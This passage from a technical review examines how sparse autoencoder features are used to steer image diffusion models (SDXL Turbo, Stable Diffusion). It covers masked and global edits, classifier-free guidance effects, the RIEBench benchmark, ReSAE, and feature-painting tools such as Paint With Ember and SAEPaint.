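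The formula subtracts one unit of every chosen feature at every position outside the mask, whether or not the feature was active there. It is therefore not quite equivalent to the original plan, although the paper describes it that way.

The subtraction outside the quadrant hardly matters in practice, because β was 4,000 in the early stage. If the decoder directions have length one, each vector added inside the quadrant was 4,000 times as long as the vector of activations used to scale it. The edit was therefore almost purely a masked addition, and it produced activations far from any the model generates by itself.

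The researchers split the denoising run into an early stage (t from 1 to 0.6), a middle stage (0.6 to 0.2) and a final stage (0.2 to 0). With 50 evenly spaced steps, the stages last about 20, 20 and 10 steps. They used the SAE trained at t = 1 for the early stage, the one trained at t = 0.5 for the middle stage and the one trained at t = 0 for the final stage.

In the early stage, the edit mostly worked. Bees, books and dogs appeared in the chosen quadrants, and an untargeted flower remained. The researchers then ran a larger test with ten objects and all four quadrants. A segmentation model scored how much each pixel looked like the object, and an edit counted as a success if the center of mass of these scores fell in the right quadrant. The edits succeeded 80 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance.

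In the middle stage, success fell to 35 percent. Ten objects and four quadrants make 40 combinations. If each counted once, 35 percent would be 14 successes, compared with 10 expected by chance, and that difference could easily be luck. The pictures were distorted, but the main objects stayed where they were.

In one failed edit, the prompt had produced a large book and a tea cup, and the researchers tried to move the book to the top left quadrant. The book didn't move, but the tea cup turned into a second book. A mask at this stage could therefore still change what an object was, even though it couldn't rearrange the scene.

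In the final stage, the success rate was 23 percent and only small details changed.

The edit strength β was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage. The middle-stage edit was ten times weaker than the early one, which could partly explain why it failed. But it already distorted the pictures, so a stronger edit would probably have damaged them further before it moved anything. The success rate covers only the object's location, and Tinaz and colleagues didn't measure how much the other three quadrants changed.

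### Changing the style of the whole image

For global edits, the researchers chose features for a cartoon look, for sea and sand, and for paintings. They added one feature at a time, at every position of the same bottleneck block:

h′ᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ + β · (‖zᵢⱼ‖ / Σ‖z‖) · f

The denominator sums over all 64 positions, so the weights across the grid add up to β. With β = 8, the average weight per position is 0.125. The masked formula has no such denominator, so a masked strength of 4,000 and a global strength of 8 are on different scales. The results below therefore do not compare masked and global edits of equal force.

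The evaluation compared images generated from 1,000 prompts with and without each edit. An edit succeeded if it raised the CLIP similarity between the image and the feature's labels. The table also includes the masked results.

| Stage | Masked: β | Masked: object in the right quadrant | Global: β | Global: success | Global: CLIP gain | Global: LPIPS from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4,000 | 80% | 8 | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
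| Middle | 400 | 35% | 10 | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 1,000 | 23% | 10 | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

(In their text, Tinaz and colleagues swap the early and final success rates. The table follows their detailed results for each feature.)

The middle stage was clearly the best time to change the style. The images took on the cartoon look or the sandy texture, more strongly at higher β, and objects stayed in place. The evidence that objects stayed in place comes from looking at the images. We can't confirm it from the LPIPS of 0.385, because a successful style change also raises LPIPS.

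Early global edits changed the picture more than any others, but at every strength tested they rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Their success rate of 69 percent is modest, because any increase in similarity counted as a success, however small, and a change unrelated to the feature would raise the similarity about half the time. For the sea and sand feature, the early success rate was only 58 percent.

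The final stage is harder to judge. The researchers call these edits ineffective, and the pictures did show only minor changes in texture. But the edits also disturbed the image very little. Dividing the CLIP gain by the LPIPS distance gives about 0.05 for both the final and the middle stage, and 0.01 for the early stage. Late edits therefore seem to have moved the image toward the intended result, but only slightly. They also had half as many steps in which to act, but raising the strength didn't help much, so there may be too little left to change by then.

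There are two plausible explanations for the early failure. Tinaz and colleagues favor the first, which is that the model doesn't settle the style until later, so an early push toward "cartoon" has no style to change. The second is that the early SAE has no good cartoon feature. The researchers chose the three features at t = 0.5 and then looked for the closest match, by label, in the SAEs for the other stages. Their measurements suggest that early features are less distinct. The labels of a single feature had less in common at t = 1 than at t = 0 (0.59 against 0.66 on their score), and the labels of different features were more alike (0.43 against 0.34).

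In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Tinaz and colleagues switched on four early features. The images that activated these features most strongly looked like comic book covers, computer screens, books and game art. Each feature gave different pictures similar lines and edge directions but didn't impose an artistic style. The researchers concluded that early features have more to do with these low-level properties than with the things people would name them after. A "books" feature, for example, might represent rectangular, book-like shapes.

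A direct test would be to take the cartoon direction from t = 0.5 and add it in the early steps. Surkov and colleagues' experiments with SDXL base come close to this because they used the same feature direction at every step.

### Features from SDXL Turbo in a slower model

SDXL Turbo was distilled from SDXL base, meaning it was trained to reach a similar result in far fewer steps. Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs only on one-step runs of SDXL Turbo, then used them on SDXL base without further training.

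To check whether this was reasonable, they generated 100 images with SDXL base in 20 steps and measured how well the SAEs reconstructed its activations. The SAEs captured a high share of the variance throughout. The set of active features soon stabilized, with strong overlap from one step to the next. SDXL base used a larger grid in this test, with 1,024 positions per image instead of 256, but the SAEs still apply because they handle one position at a time.

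This transfer makes separate SAEs for each stage seem less necessary, at least for steering. Even Tinaz and colleagues found that their SAE for pure noise worked for the first 40 percent of the run. One-step activations also take much less computation to collect. Surkov and colleagues expect their features to work in most of the 8,700 adaptations of SDXL that were available online in October 2025, but they didn't test this.

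### Why classifier-free guidance changes the sign of the edit

SDXL base normally uses classifier-free guidance. Call the noise prediction from the run with the prompt (the conditional pass) p, and the one from the run with an empty prompt (the unconditional pass) q. At each step, the model then uses

guided prediction = q + w · (p − q) = w · p − (w − 1) · q

The weight w is usually well above 1, so this exaggerates whatever the prompt changed but not what is the same in both passes.

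Now force a feature. Suppose that adding it to a pass shifts that pass's prediction by g, that the shift is the same in both passes, and that it grows in proportion to the strength. Adding the feature to both passes gives

w · (p + g) − (w − 1) · (q + g) = guided prediction + g

The feature still has an effect, but guidance doesn't amplify it, while it does amplify the prompt. If the feature goes only into the conditional pass, the shift is w · g. If the researcher also subtracts it from the unconditional pass, the result is

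w · (p + g) − (w − 1) · (q − g) = guided prediction + (2w − 1) · g

| Intervention | Shift | With w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add to both passes | g | 1 g |
| Add to the conditional pass only | w · g | 7.5 g |
| Add to the conditional pass, subtract from the unconditional one | (2w − 1) · g | 14 g |

Surkov and colleagues show all three versions with the tiger texture feature. When they added it to both passes, no tiger texture was visible, even though they had doubled the strength. Adding it to the conditional pass alone worked, but they got the best result by also subtracting it from the unconditional pass. They use this third version with SDXL base.

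The calculation predicts the same order. At w = 7.5, doubling the strength in both passes would give a shift of 2g, against 7.5g and 14g for the other two. (They don't give the guidance weight for this example, but the order is the same for any w above 2.)

They say that the two effects "inhibit each other", which is stronger than the calculation supports. In the linear case, the shift is small but never disappears. Real networks aren't linear, though, and the feature may have different effects in the two passes. If the shifts are g₁ in the conditional pass and g₂ in the unconditional one, the total is w · g₁ − (w − 1) · g₂. At w = 7.5, this is zero when g₂ is about 15 percent larger than g₁. A feature could well have a larger effect in the unconditional pass, where no prompt competes with it. That would explain why the texture was invisible even at double strength, but nobody has measured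 the two shifts.

The comparison also doesn't show whether subtracting the feature is a better method or only produces a larger shift. At w = 7.5, multiplying the strength of the conditional-only version by 1.9 would produce the same total shift. Splitting the shift between two passes probably helps somewhat, because neither set of activations has to move as far from normal.

None of this helps keep an edit inside a mask. The shift g covers the entire image, so guidance amplifies any changes that spread outside the mask by the same factor as the edit inside it.

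The calculation also casts doubt on part of Tinaz and colleagues' explanation for their very large β. They suggest that the unconditional pass weakened the intervention by letting information bypass it. If they edited only the conditional pass, as this implies, guidance should have amplified the edit, by a factor of 8.5 with their formula and settings. Their other suggestion, that information bypassed the edit through the U-net's skip connections, is more convincing. These connections carry activations from the downward half of the network straight to the upward half, skipping the bottleneck, where the researchers made all their edits.

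### Moving the window in SDXL base

Surkov and colleagues tried seven features on a picture of a pirate and one of a cat. They also offer a version of their painting app for SDXL base that lets users choose the steps at which a feature is active.

| Feature | Block | Where they added it | Strength (pirate / cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" (2301) | down.2.1 | Whole grid | 10 / 5 |
| Cartoon (4998) | down.2.1 | Whole grid | 5 / 5 |
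| Ears (1941) | up.0.0 | Ears | 5 / 3 |
| Beard (3742) | up.0.0 | Chin and beard area | −5 / 3 |
| Fur (90) | up.0.1 | Pirate's face and beard; cat except its ears | 3 / 2 |
| Tiger texture (4977) | up.0.1 | Pirate's face; cat except its ears | 3 / 3 |
| Giraffe pattern (3718) | up.0.1 | Pirate's face; cat except its ears | 3 / 1 |

The negative strength means that they subtracted the beard feature from the pirate.

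They applied each feature over two series of denoising windows. In the first, the intervention started later each time but always lasted until the end of the run: steps 0–25, 5–25, 10–25, 15–25 and 20–25. In the second, a five-step window moved through the run: steps 0–5, 5–10, 10–15, 15–20 and 20–25.

Intervening throughout the run changed the original picture a lot, and starting later kept more of it intact. This is consistent with the layout forming first, but the first series can't prove it because the later edits are also smaller overall. A window of 0–25 adds the feature 25 times, while a window of 20–25 adds it only five times. The five-step windows test timing more fairly because they all add the feature the same number of times.

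In that second series, features from up.0.1, the style block, started working later than features from down.2.1, the composition block. This fits with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that layout can be changed early and style in the middle. It also means that the best time to force a feature in Stable Diffusion 1.4 might be different outside the bottleneck, the only place their study tested edits.

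The evidence from SDXL base consists of two pictures per feature, with no scores. Surkov and colleagues note that success varies with the feature and the image, and that global and compositional features remain hard to identify and control. They chose the regions themselves and never compared applying the same feature inside a mask and across the whole image, so the experiment provides better evidence about timing than about the value of a mask.

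However, timing affects whether a drawn mask stays in the right place. To put tiger stripes on a cat, the user draws a mask around the cat in a generated image, then generates the image again with the feature switched on. If the feature is on from step 0, it can alter the layout, and the cat may no longer fill the masked area. Switching it on after the layout has settled avoids this, and a texture feature works nearly as well when it starts late. By contrast, when the user wants to place a new object, there is nothing to draw around yet, and Tinaz and colleagues' evidence indicates that the mask has to act in the early steps.

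## RIEBench: moving features between images inside object masks

In the experiments so far, researchers usually chose the features or regions themselves and often judged the results by eye. Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark, RIEBench, that automates most of these choices and scores the results. It takes features that were active in one picture and adds them to another, usually inside a mask drawn by a segmentation model. They ran it on four-step SDXL Turbo, using their best SAEs (k = 160).

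### Giving a bunny the features of a pig

The main example uses the prompt "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig" in place of "bunny". To make the bunny more like a pig, the method moves features from the pig picture (the source) to the bunny picture (the target).

The model first generates both pictures from the same starting noise, using prompts that share most of their words, so the pictures should have a lot in common. Grounded SAM2, a tool that outlines whatever a phrase names, then finds the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other.

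The next step is to find the features that distinguish the pig from the bunny. Each feature gets the score

γ = s(source) / Σ s(source) − s(target) / Σ s(target)

Here s(source) is the feature's activation averaged over the source mask and the four denoising steps, and s(target) is the same average for the target mask. The sums run over all features in the same block, so the score is the feature's share of all activation in the pig minus its share in the bunny.

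A made-up example shows why shares are better than raw activations. Suppose the activations add up to 200 in the pig and 250 in the bunny. A snout feature with activation 10 in the pig and 1 in the bunny has shares of 5 and 0.4 percent, so it ranks high. A "big eyes" feature with activation 8 in the pig and 10 in the bunny has a share of 4 percent in both, so its score is zero and it stays out of the edit. It would have looked like a bunny feature by raw activation, even though both prompts mention big eyes.

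The researchers put all 20,480 features from the four blocks in one list. They then run the bunny prompt again, adding the features from the top of the list and subtracting those from the bottom, which are the most bunny-like.

They average each feature's value over the mask before adding it, so every position in the region gets the same vector, though the vector can change between denoising steps. They chose averaging to imitate what people can do in their painting app. Each edit is an ordinary masked intervention, except that it switches on many features at once.

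### Nine kinds of edit

The prompts come from PIEBench, a benchmark for editing images by changing the prompt. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples in each of nine categories and wrote the phrases for the segmentation tool. They then inspected the images and kept the 296 pairs in which the relevant objects were visible and the masks covered them and nothing else.

| Edit | Pairs | Example | Where the added features go |
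|---|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | A bunny becomes a pig | Source mask |
| Add object | 27 | A woman gets flowers in her hair | Source mask |
| Delete object | 43 | A laptop disappears from a lion's table | Target mask |
| Change content | 21 | A calm woman laughs | Source mask |
| Change pose | 20 | A dog lying down jumps up | Source mask |
| Change color | 30 | A black raven turns white | Target mask |
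| Change material | 26 | A young man becomes a robot | Target mask |
| Change background | 46 | Woods become a city | Target mask |
| Change style | 47 | A photograph becomes pixel art | Whole grid |

The choice of mask mostly depends on whether the edit needs a new outline. A pig and a bunny have different shapes, so turning a bunny into a pig means adding pig features where the pig was in the source picture and removing bunny features where the bunny is in the target picture. A black raven can keep its outline when it is turned white, so that edit stays inside the target mask.

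When the task is to add an object, the target picture has nothing to outline, so the researchers use the source mask for both pictures. To delete an object, they compare it with the rest of its own picture, then subtract the features typical of the object and add those typical of its surroundings, all inside the object's mask.

Style has no outline, so style edits use the whole grid and give every position the same values. In the pixel art example, this changed the picture too much, and the researchers conclude that style edits need fewer features and probably a lower strength. This isn't surprising, because editing the whole grid makes a larger total change.

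(The paper is inconsistent about some of this. A list in its appendix has color, material, background and style edits using the source mask and keeping each feature's spatial pattern. The captions of the examples contradict the list and give reasons, so the table follows the captions. The averaging follows the main text.)

### How to read the scores

LPIPS measures how much each edited picture differs from the original bunny picture, and CLIP similarity measures how well it matches the pig prompt. The researchers plot LPIPS on the horizontal axis and CLIP similarity on the vertical axis. The unedited bunny has an LPIPS of zero, so it sits at the left edge. Moving more features, or doubling their strength, generally shifts the result to the right, and a useful edit also shifts it up.

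Two methods can be compared by which has the higher CLIP similarity at the same LPIPS value. This is fairer than comparing them at equal strength, because a strength of 1 means something different for an SAE feature than for a neuron.

LPIPS covers the whole picture, though, so the plot can't show how much of the change stayed inside the mask. A pig in a slightly altered meadow and a half-finished pig in an untouched meadow could have the same LPIPS. Comparing categories is also risky, since a new background has to change far more of the picture than flowers in someone's hair.

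### SAE features against neurons and dense steering

Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with two alternatives. The first moves the network's own neurons, ranked in a similar way. The second, dense steering, uses no dictionary or ranking. It adds the average of the block's whole update inside the source mask and subtracts the corresponding average for the target mask.

In most categories, the three methods achieved similar CLIP gains at the same LPIPS. SAE features and dense steering were clearly better than neurons for changing content, color, material and style. Neurons did best at changing objects when the edit could alter the picture a lot.

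No method could change a pose well. The researchers point out that their edits add a constant vector across a region. Making a dog jump would require different changes to its legs, its body and the ground beneath it.

The SAEs needed far fewer parts. The comparison moved 40 to 640 features, or 12,800 to 204,800 neurons, the larger number being every neuron in the four blocks. In EPFL's online demo, which uses the SAEs with k = 10, the sliders run from 1 to 64 features and from 1,000 to 64,000 neurons.

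Dense steering also works well, which makes the SAE result less impressive. The paper's introduction says that SAE features allow more fine-grained transfer than either alternative, but the scores don't show better edits than dense steering for the same amount of change. When many features are transferred at once, an SAE edit is unlikely to be much better because, as Surkov and colleagues note, it approaches the dense edit as the number of features grows, apart from reconstruction error.

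A small set of features should still be easier to adjust than the dense vector. Someone who wants the pig's snout but not its pink skin could leave out the features for pink skin, while the dense vector contains both. This may be the best practical argument for SAEs here, but RIEBench doesn't test it.

### The laptop that came back

In the deletion example, the original prompt describes a lion in a suit at a table with a laptop. The edit suppresses laptop features inside the laptop's mask, but the laptop appears elsewhere in the image. Surkov and colleagues call this a frequent failure but don't say how frequent.

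This probably happens because the edited run still uses the original prompt, which mentions a laptop. Cross-attention carries that information to every position in the grid, and the edit counteracts it only inside the mask. If the model can't draw the laptop in its usual place, it can still draw it elsewhere on the table.

A more accurate mask would not prevent this off-target change. In the locality test, changes leaked out of the edited area, but here the rest of the picture changes because something is missing. Suppressing the laptop features across the whole grid would be an obvious remedy, so removing an object may require a global intervention even when adding one requires a mask. The benchmark does not test global suppression.

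The scores are also poor at detecting this failure. The edit prompt describes a lion in a suit at a table and doesn't mention a laptop. A picture with the laptop in a new place still fits that description, so its CLIP similarity may be almost as high as that of a picture without the laptop.

### Which blocks supplied the features

The researchers ranked features from all four blocks together, so they could count how many of the selected features came from each block. Up.0.1, the style block, was the most relevant for changes of color, material, background and style. Up.0.0, the detail block, was the most relevant for the other five categories. Mid.0 and down.2.1 contributed little to any category.

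The result for down.2.1 surprised the researchers, because its features had strong effects in their painting app. The ranking may explain part of this, because it selects features before any edit, by how much their activation differs between the masks rather than by their effect on the picture. If a block spreads its activation over many features, each has a small share and few reach the top of the list. Surkov and colleagues also take the counts as a sign that mid.0 has little causal effect, though their earlier tests are better evidence for that.

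For up.0.0, whose features need a suitable context, they suggest that the paired prompts helped. Two nearly identical prompts usually provide that context.

### Why matched prompts make the task easier

The other blocks have the same advantage. The source features come from a run with the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so they were active together in a very similar picture. The model also produced their values itself, at least before any doubling. The mask comes from a finished picture, so it covers a place where the object makes sense.

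Switching on a tiger feature in a classroom image has none of these advantages. The feature is used alone, its strength has to be guessed, and nothing else in the scene supports it. A good RIEBench score is therefore weak evidence that a single feature will work on an unrelated prompt. Xu and colleagues' masked edits come closer to testing that, because they use one feature at a time, chosen by a text query.

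RIEBench also doesn't measure the benefit of masking, because all the methods within each category work in the same kind of region. Nobody compared the pig edit with the same edit run across the whole grid or in a mask of the same size in the wrong place.

### The same pairs as a test of SAE design

Yeung and colleagues used all 296 pairs to compare different kinds of SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their own design, ReSAE, is meant to address redundancy between denoising steps. Activations change slowly during denoising, so an SAE trained on the whole sequence can waste much of its capacity describing the same information repeatedly.

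ReSAE takes the activations of the U-net's middle block at six of the 50 steps. For each position on the 8 by 8 grid, a linear predictor estimates the activation at each of the five later steps from the activation at the previous selected step. These estimates explain 67 percent of the variance at those five steps. The SAE then learns from the first activation and the five residuals, which are the parts the predictors missed. It treats all six as one vector of 7,680 numbers and describes them with an average of 50 active features out of 3,840.

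Each feature therefore has a separate decoder direction for each of the six steps. If uᵢ is the feature's own contribution at step i and Wᵢ is the predictor, the direction is

fᵢ = Wᵢ · fᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ

A feature that first contributes in the middle of the run has a direction of zero before that. Afterwards, the predictors carry it forward.

This design does help show when something changed. Yeung and colleagues switched from one prompt of a pair to the other partway through generation, at one of four steps, and trained a classifier to identify the step from the SAE features. It was right 45 percent of the time with ReSAE and 31 percent with an SAE trained on the same sequence without residuals, against 25 percent by chance. (Separate SAEs trained on the residuals of each step did better still, at 63 percent.)

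To steer, they averaged each picture's features over its edited region, took the difference between the two averages, decoded it, and added the result inside the mask of the picture to be edited. They left six pairs unedited because one of the masks was empty on the coarse grid. They tried several steering strengths, then estimated each method's CLIP gain at average LPIPS distances of 0.15 and 0.25.

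| Method | CLIP gain at LPIPS 0.15 | CLIP gain at LPIPS 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| Separate SAEs on residuals, 50 active features per step | 0.163 | 0.279 |
| Separate SAEs on residuals, 10 per step | 0.198 | 0.365 |
| One SAE on the whole sequence, no residuals | 0.146 | 0.330 |
| Separate SAEs, no residuals, 50 per step | 0.099 | 0.255 |
| Separate SAEs, no residuals, 10 per step | 0.190 | 0.387 |
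| Matryoshka SAE (features grouped by step) | 0.155 | 0.317 |
| SAE from the first step, reused at every step | 0.135 | 0.251 |
| One SAE trained on all steps pooled | 0.106 | 0.204 |
| Dense steering, no SAE | 0.139 | 0.319 |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For ReSAE at 0.25, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.195 to 0.489, which includes every other estimate in that column. Pairwise comparisons are more sensitive, but the only clear difference was ReSAE's lead over the pooled SAE at 0.25. Yeung and colleagues conclude that this test does not distinguish between the designs.

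The test was unlikely to distinguish the SAEs because it moves the full difference between the two sets of features. Two SAEs can divide an activation into very different features that still add up to nearly the same total. Dense steering, which never divides the activation, again performed about as well as the rest. A test of the features themselves would have to move only a few at a time.

An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, seemed to favor the residual design. It scored each method by dividing its CLIP gain by its LPIPS distance, even though the methods changed the images by different amounts. ReSAE's predecessor scored 0.69 and the next best design 0.45, but the predecessor's CLIP gain was only 0.134, with a stated uncertainty of 0.080. The ratio also depends on the strength of the edit: in the table above, the separate SAEs without residuals and with 50 features per step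 score 0.66 at the smaller distance and 1.02 at the larger one. Comparing methods at the same LPIPS distance avoids this problem.

All these gains are small compared with the effect of generating a picture directly from the other prompt. In the May version, doing that raised the CLIP score by 3.10, at an LPIPS distance of 0.57 from the original. The best masked edit in the table raised the score by 0.387 at a distance of 0.25, which is about 12 percent of the gain with 44 percent as much change. The gains may be small partly because the edits change only the middle block, which the U-net's skip connections bypass.

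Yeung and colleagues also switched on single features in that version, using an empty prompt. They added each feature either at one position or at all 64, with a different range of strengths for each case. A feature that was strongest in the middle of the run produced a torso wearing jewelry when added at one position, and gave the whole picture a jewelry-like structure when added everywhere. An early feature changed more of the picture outside its position than the middle one did, and a late feature had no clear effect. The main comparison includes only these three features, but it is one of the few that apply the same feature both locally and globally.

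## Paint With Ember: drawing an image with features

Paint With Ember, which Goodfire released in 2025, had users draw the masks themselves, whereas RIEBench relied on a segmentation tool. A canvas largely replaced the text prompt. The user picked a concept such as "pyramid" from a palette and painted it where it should appear. SDXL Turbo then generated a picture while Paint With Ember injected activations for that concept in the painted area.

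The tool is no longer available. Bissell (2025) demonstrated it live in the conference talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, but according to the conference's page on the talk, the demo "has since been retired". Goodfire still lists the tool's SAE for download on its Hugging Face page.

Nearly everything known about Paint With Ember comes from its maker, Goodfire, as selected examples and a brief mention of user testing. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, the article Goodfire published with the tool, gives no success rates and doesn't measure how much a painted concept changed the rest of the picture. This change would be hard to measure because someone who starts from a blank canvas has no original picture to compare with.

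### From features to factors

Goodfire trained its own SAE on down.2.1, the composition block. It has 10,240 features, twice as many as the one Surkov and colleagues mostly used, and k is again 10. This type of SAE (BatchTopK) keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of positions, so k is an average, and a position can have more or fewer than ten active features.

Hundreds of features can be active in one picture, which is too many to paint with one at a time. Goodfire grouped them with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), following *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, in which Olah and colleagues (2018) grouped neurons in the same way. Let X be a table with a row for each of the 256 positions and a column for each of the 10,240 features. NMF looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to X:

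X ≈ W · H

Each row of H lists how much of each feature one group, or factor, contains. W gives the strength of each factor at each position, so it can be laid out as one 16 by 16 grid per factor. Goodfire found that three to eight factors usually divided a picture most intuitively. With three factors, one example split into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field.

A made-up picture with four positions and four features shows how this works:

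| Position | Cat eyes | Fur | Grass | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

In the table, fur is always twice as strong as cat eyes, and grass is always three times as strong as shade. Two factors can therefore reproduce the table exactly. "Cat" is 1 part eyes and 2 parts fur, and "lawn" is 3 parts grass and 1 part shade. The cat factor's strengths at the four positions are 3, 0, 1 and 0, and the lawn factor's are 0, 1, 1 and 2. For real pictures, factors reproduce the table only approximately.

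Each action in the tool changes these strengths:

| Action | Cat: top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paint cat at strength 3 in the top right | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Drag the cat from top left to bottom right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Erase the cat in the top left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Halve the cat everywhere | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is a masked intervention, which changes features only at selected positions. Scaling a factor across the image is a proportional intervention, which multiplies the factor's existing activation at each position. It can't put a cat in the two positions on the right because the factor isn't active there.

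The user could also change what a factor contains. Lowering the fur in "cat" from 2 parts to 1 would change H but not W, so every cat in the picture would lose half its fur. In Goodfire's example, this kind of edit made a sailboat look more like a ship with large sails.

Because the SAE's decoder only adds up directions, each factor is equivalent to one direction, the weighted sum of its features' decoder directions. Painting with a factor is therefore the same operation as painting with a feature, but it uses this summed direction instead of a single feature's.

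### The top feature of a cat head

Goodfire's most useful example for single-feature steering is a factor, or blend of features, for a cat's head. No single feature in the SAE seemed to represent a whole cat head. Goodfire lists nine features for various styles and parts of cats, including eyes, close-ups of the face and the fur around it. Painting with the full blend produced a cat's head, while using only its strongest feature produced a different creature.

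The most active feature in a region is therefore not always enough to produce what the region shows. This may explain some failures when researchers force one feature on an unrelated prompt, since the other features in the blend are missing.

Another possible explanation is that removing the rest of the blend weakens the total push, which Goodfire doesn't mention compensating for. When Surkov and colleagues switched on single features with an empty prompt, they multiplied the feature's average activation by k to make up for the features they had turned off. A fair test of the cat head would make a similar adjustment and include more than one factor, particularly since Goodfire reports that a single feature dominates many factors. For those, the top feature alone should give nearly the same result as the full blend.

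In Bissell's demonstration, the strongest feature in a "lion face" factor also represented a lion's face. Turning it down while turning up a more rat-like feature smoothly changed the lion into a more rat-like animal, and reducing the mane made the lion look more like a tiger. Some combinations along the way produced odd images. The only outside account among these sources is by Strad, a recent graduate. Strad combined an ocean wave, tall grass, a pyramid and skyscraper facades in one picture and was pleased with the tool, but didn't test it systematically.

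### Features for actions and positions

Some features represent actions. Goodfire painted one for putting hands on one's face in distress onto various animals and a Minecraft character. A monkey raised its paws, the Minecraft character raised its block-shaped arms, and each face became agitated in a way that suited the subject. None of them grew human hands or faces. The feature's visible effect depended on what was already in the image. An action feature painted by itself can give strange results, such as an open mouth without a body.

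In Bissell's example with an "opening mouth" feature on the lion, the mouth opened a little at low strength, and the lion seemed to roar at high strength.

Another feature represents squaring up to fight. Goodfire painted it between two animals, and they turned to face each other and bared their teeth, so most of the visible change was outside the painted region. Edits at this block also spread widely in the locality test. Here the spread is the purpose of the edit, but a measure that counted all change outside the mask as damage would give it a bad score.

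Goodfire also found features for specific things, including Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear. Finding them so early in the network was surprising. When a prompt names a specific person, usually only generic face features are active in this block, and later cross-attention layers add the likeness. So painting at this block could place a face, but probably not the likeness of most specific people.

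Goodfire says that its labels for features that represent position are often uninterpretable or misleading. Feature 770, for example, is active only in the four corners of images, and feature 6214 only along the top edge. To label each feature, Goodfire generated three pictures of it with an empty prompt and different starting noise, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe them. (EPFL notes that Goodfire took the preview technique from EPFL's work.) This labeling method is reasonable for a feature that represents a boat, but "top edge" has no appearance of its own, so the pictures show something arbitrary and the label describes that.

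A user who trusted such a label could paint a "top edge" feature in the middle of the canvas and expect an object. Maps of where the feature is active in ordinary pictures would show the mistake immediately, so it is safer to check a feature against both kinds of evidence before switching it on.

Position features also interfered with the grouping, often taking up whole NMF factors that appeared as stripes along the borders. Goodfire left these features out when computing the factors, put them back when computing the strengths, and noticed no effect on the pictures.

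### When the prompt and the canvas disagree

Earlier versions of the tool accepted any prompt alongside the painting. Goodfire found that the prompt and painting could interact in unintuitive ways, especially when they specified different images. After user testing, the company limited the prompt to style because people enjoyed the tool more that way. Goodfire doesn't say how many people took part or describe the conflicts.

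The conflicts probably arise because the painting changes only one block, while later blocks still use the prompt. If the canvas has a beach and the prompt describes a classroom, those blocks receive a beach layout and add classroom details to it. A prompt such as "oil painting" causes less conflict because it mostly affects color and texture, which the model adds later.

Goodfire reports that the tool also worked well without a prompt. But this means the public version avoided the hardest case for feature steering, in which the prompt describes one thing and the feature represents another.

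### SAEPaint: one feature on a prompted picture

SAEPaint, an app by Surkov and colleagues, handles that case. The user enters any prompt, generates a picture, and paints over it with one feature. The app then regenerates the picture from the same starting noise and shows both versions side by side.

The app's source code on Hugging Face shows how a brush stroke becomes an intervention. For SDXL Turbo, the app averages the drawn mask over the square of pixels that belongs to each grid position. A square that the user has half covered gets a value of 0.5, so the edges of the mask are softer than a simple choice between 0 and 1 would make them. The weight at each position is then

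A = mask value × the feature's average activation × strength

The strength ranges from −40 to 40 and defaults to 10, which gives a fully painted position ten times the feature's average activation. This is a lot for one feature, but it is roughly comparable to the combined activation of the k = 10 features the SAE normally uses at that position. The default brush is 64 pixels wide, or two grid cells.

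SAEPaint has features from all four blocks, so it can add textures as well as objects, but it has no factors. To find a suitable feature, Surkov and colleagues recommend generating a picture that should contain it and looking at where the most active features are. Paint With Ember spared users this search, but only for one block.

SAEPaint's instructions include the warning that "not all brushes mix well with all images." The researchers don't say how many do. A tester could use the app to find out by applying the same feature, strength and mask to many prompts and counting the successes.

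### Doors on churches, but not in the sky

Before SAEs were applied to image generators, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) switched on neurons in chosen regions of an image in *GAN Dissection*. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture in one pass. Their GANs took no text prompt, and each had learned a single type of scene, such as churches or conference rooms.

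They worked mostly with the fourth layer, which has 512 units. Each unit has its own grid of activations, much like a feature. To find units for doors, they used a segmentation model to mark the doors in generated pictures. They then searched for the units with the largest causal effect, defined as

effect = (amount of door with the units forced on) − (amount of door with the units forced to zero)

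They kept the top 20 units. Objects tended to depend on several units rather than one, as Goodfire's cat head did. To insert a door, they clamped all 20 units at a single position, replacing their existing activations with their average values in places where doors normally appear.

The effect of the same edit depended heavily on where it was applied. On buildings, it could add a door, particularly where there was already a window or brickwork, and the door's size, angle, material and style matched the building. It could also enlarge an existing door. It did not add a door in the sky or on a tree.

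Bau and colleagues traced the edit through the later layers to see where it was lost. The initial change was small and identical everywhere. It grew through the network and peaked at layer 12 of 14, but its effect on the final layer was weaker near trees and sky than near buildings. They write that later layers can keep the door from appearing, although they couldn't explain how.

This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a forced activation can fail because of its surroundings, since the units and their values were the same every time. How far this applies to SDXL Turbo is less certain. A GAN trained only on churches has never had to produce a door in the sky, whereas a general text-to-image model has also learned from surreal paintings and collages. Bau and colleagues also used values typical of real doors, while SAEPaint's default is ten times a feature's average. Higher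 values might have produced a door in the sky, or only a smear, but Bau and colleagues report no such test.

To remove objects, the researchers set the units to zero across the whole picture. Switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms. The researchers suggest that an object is hard to remove when the scene nearly always contains it.

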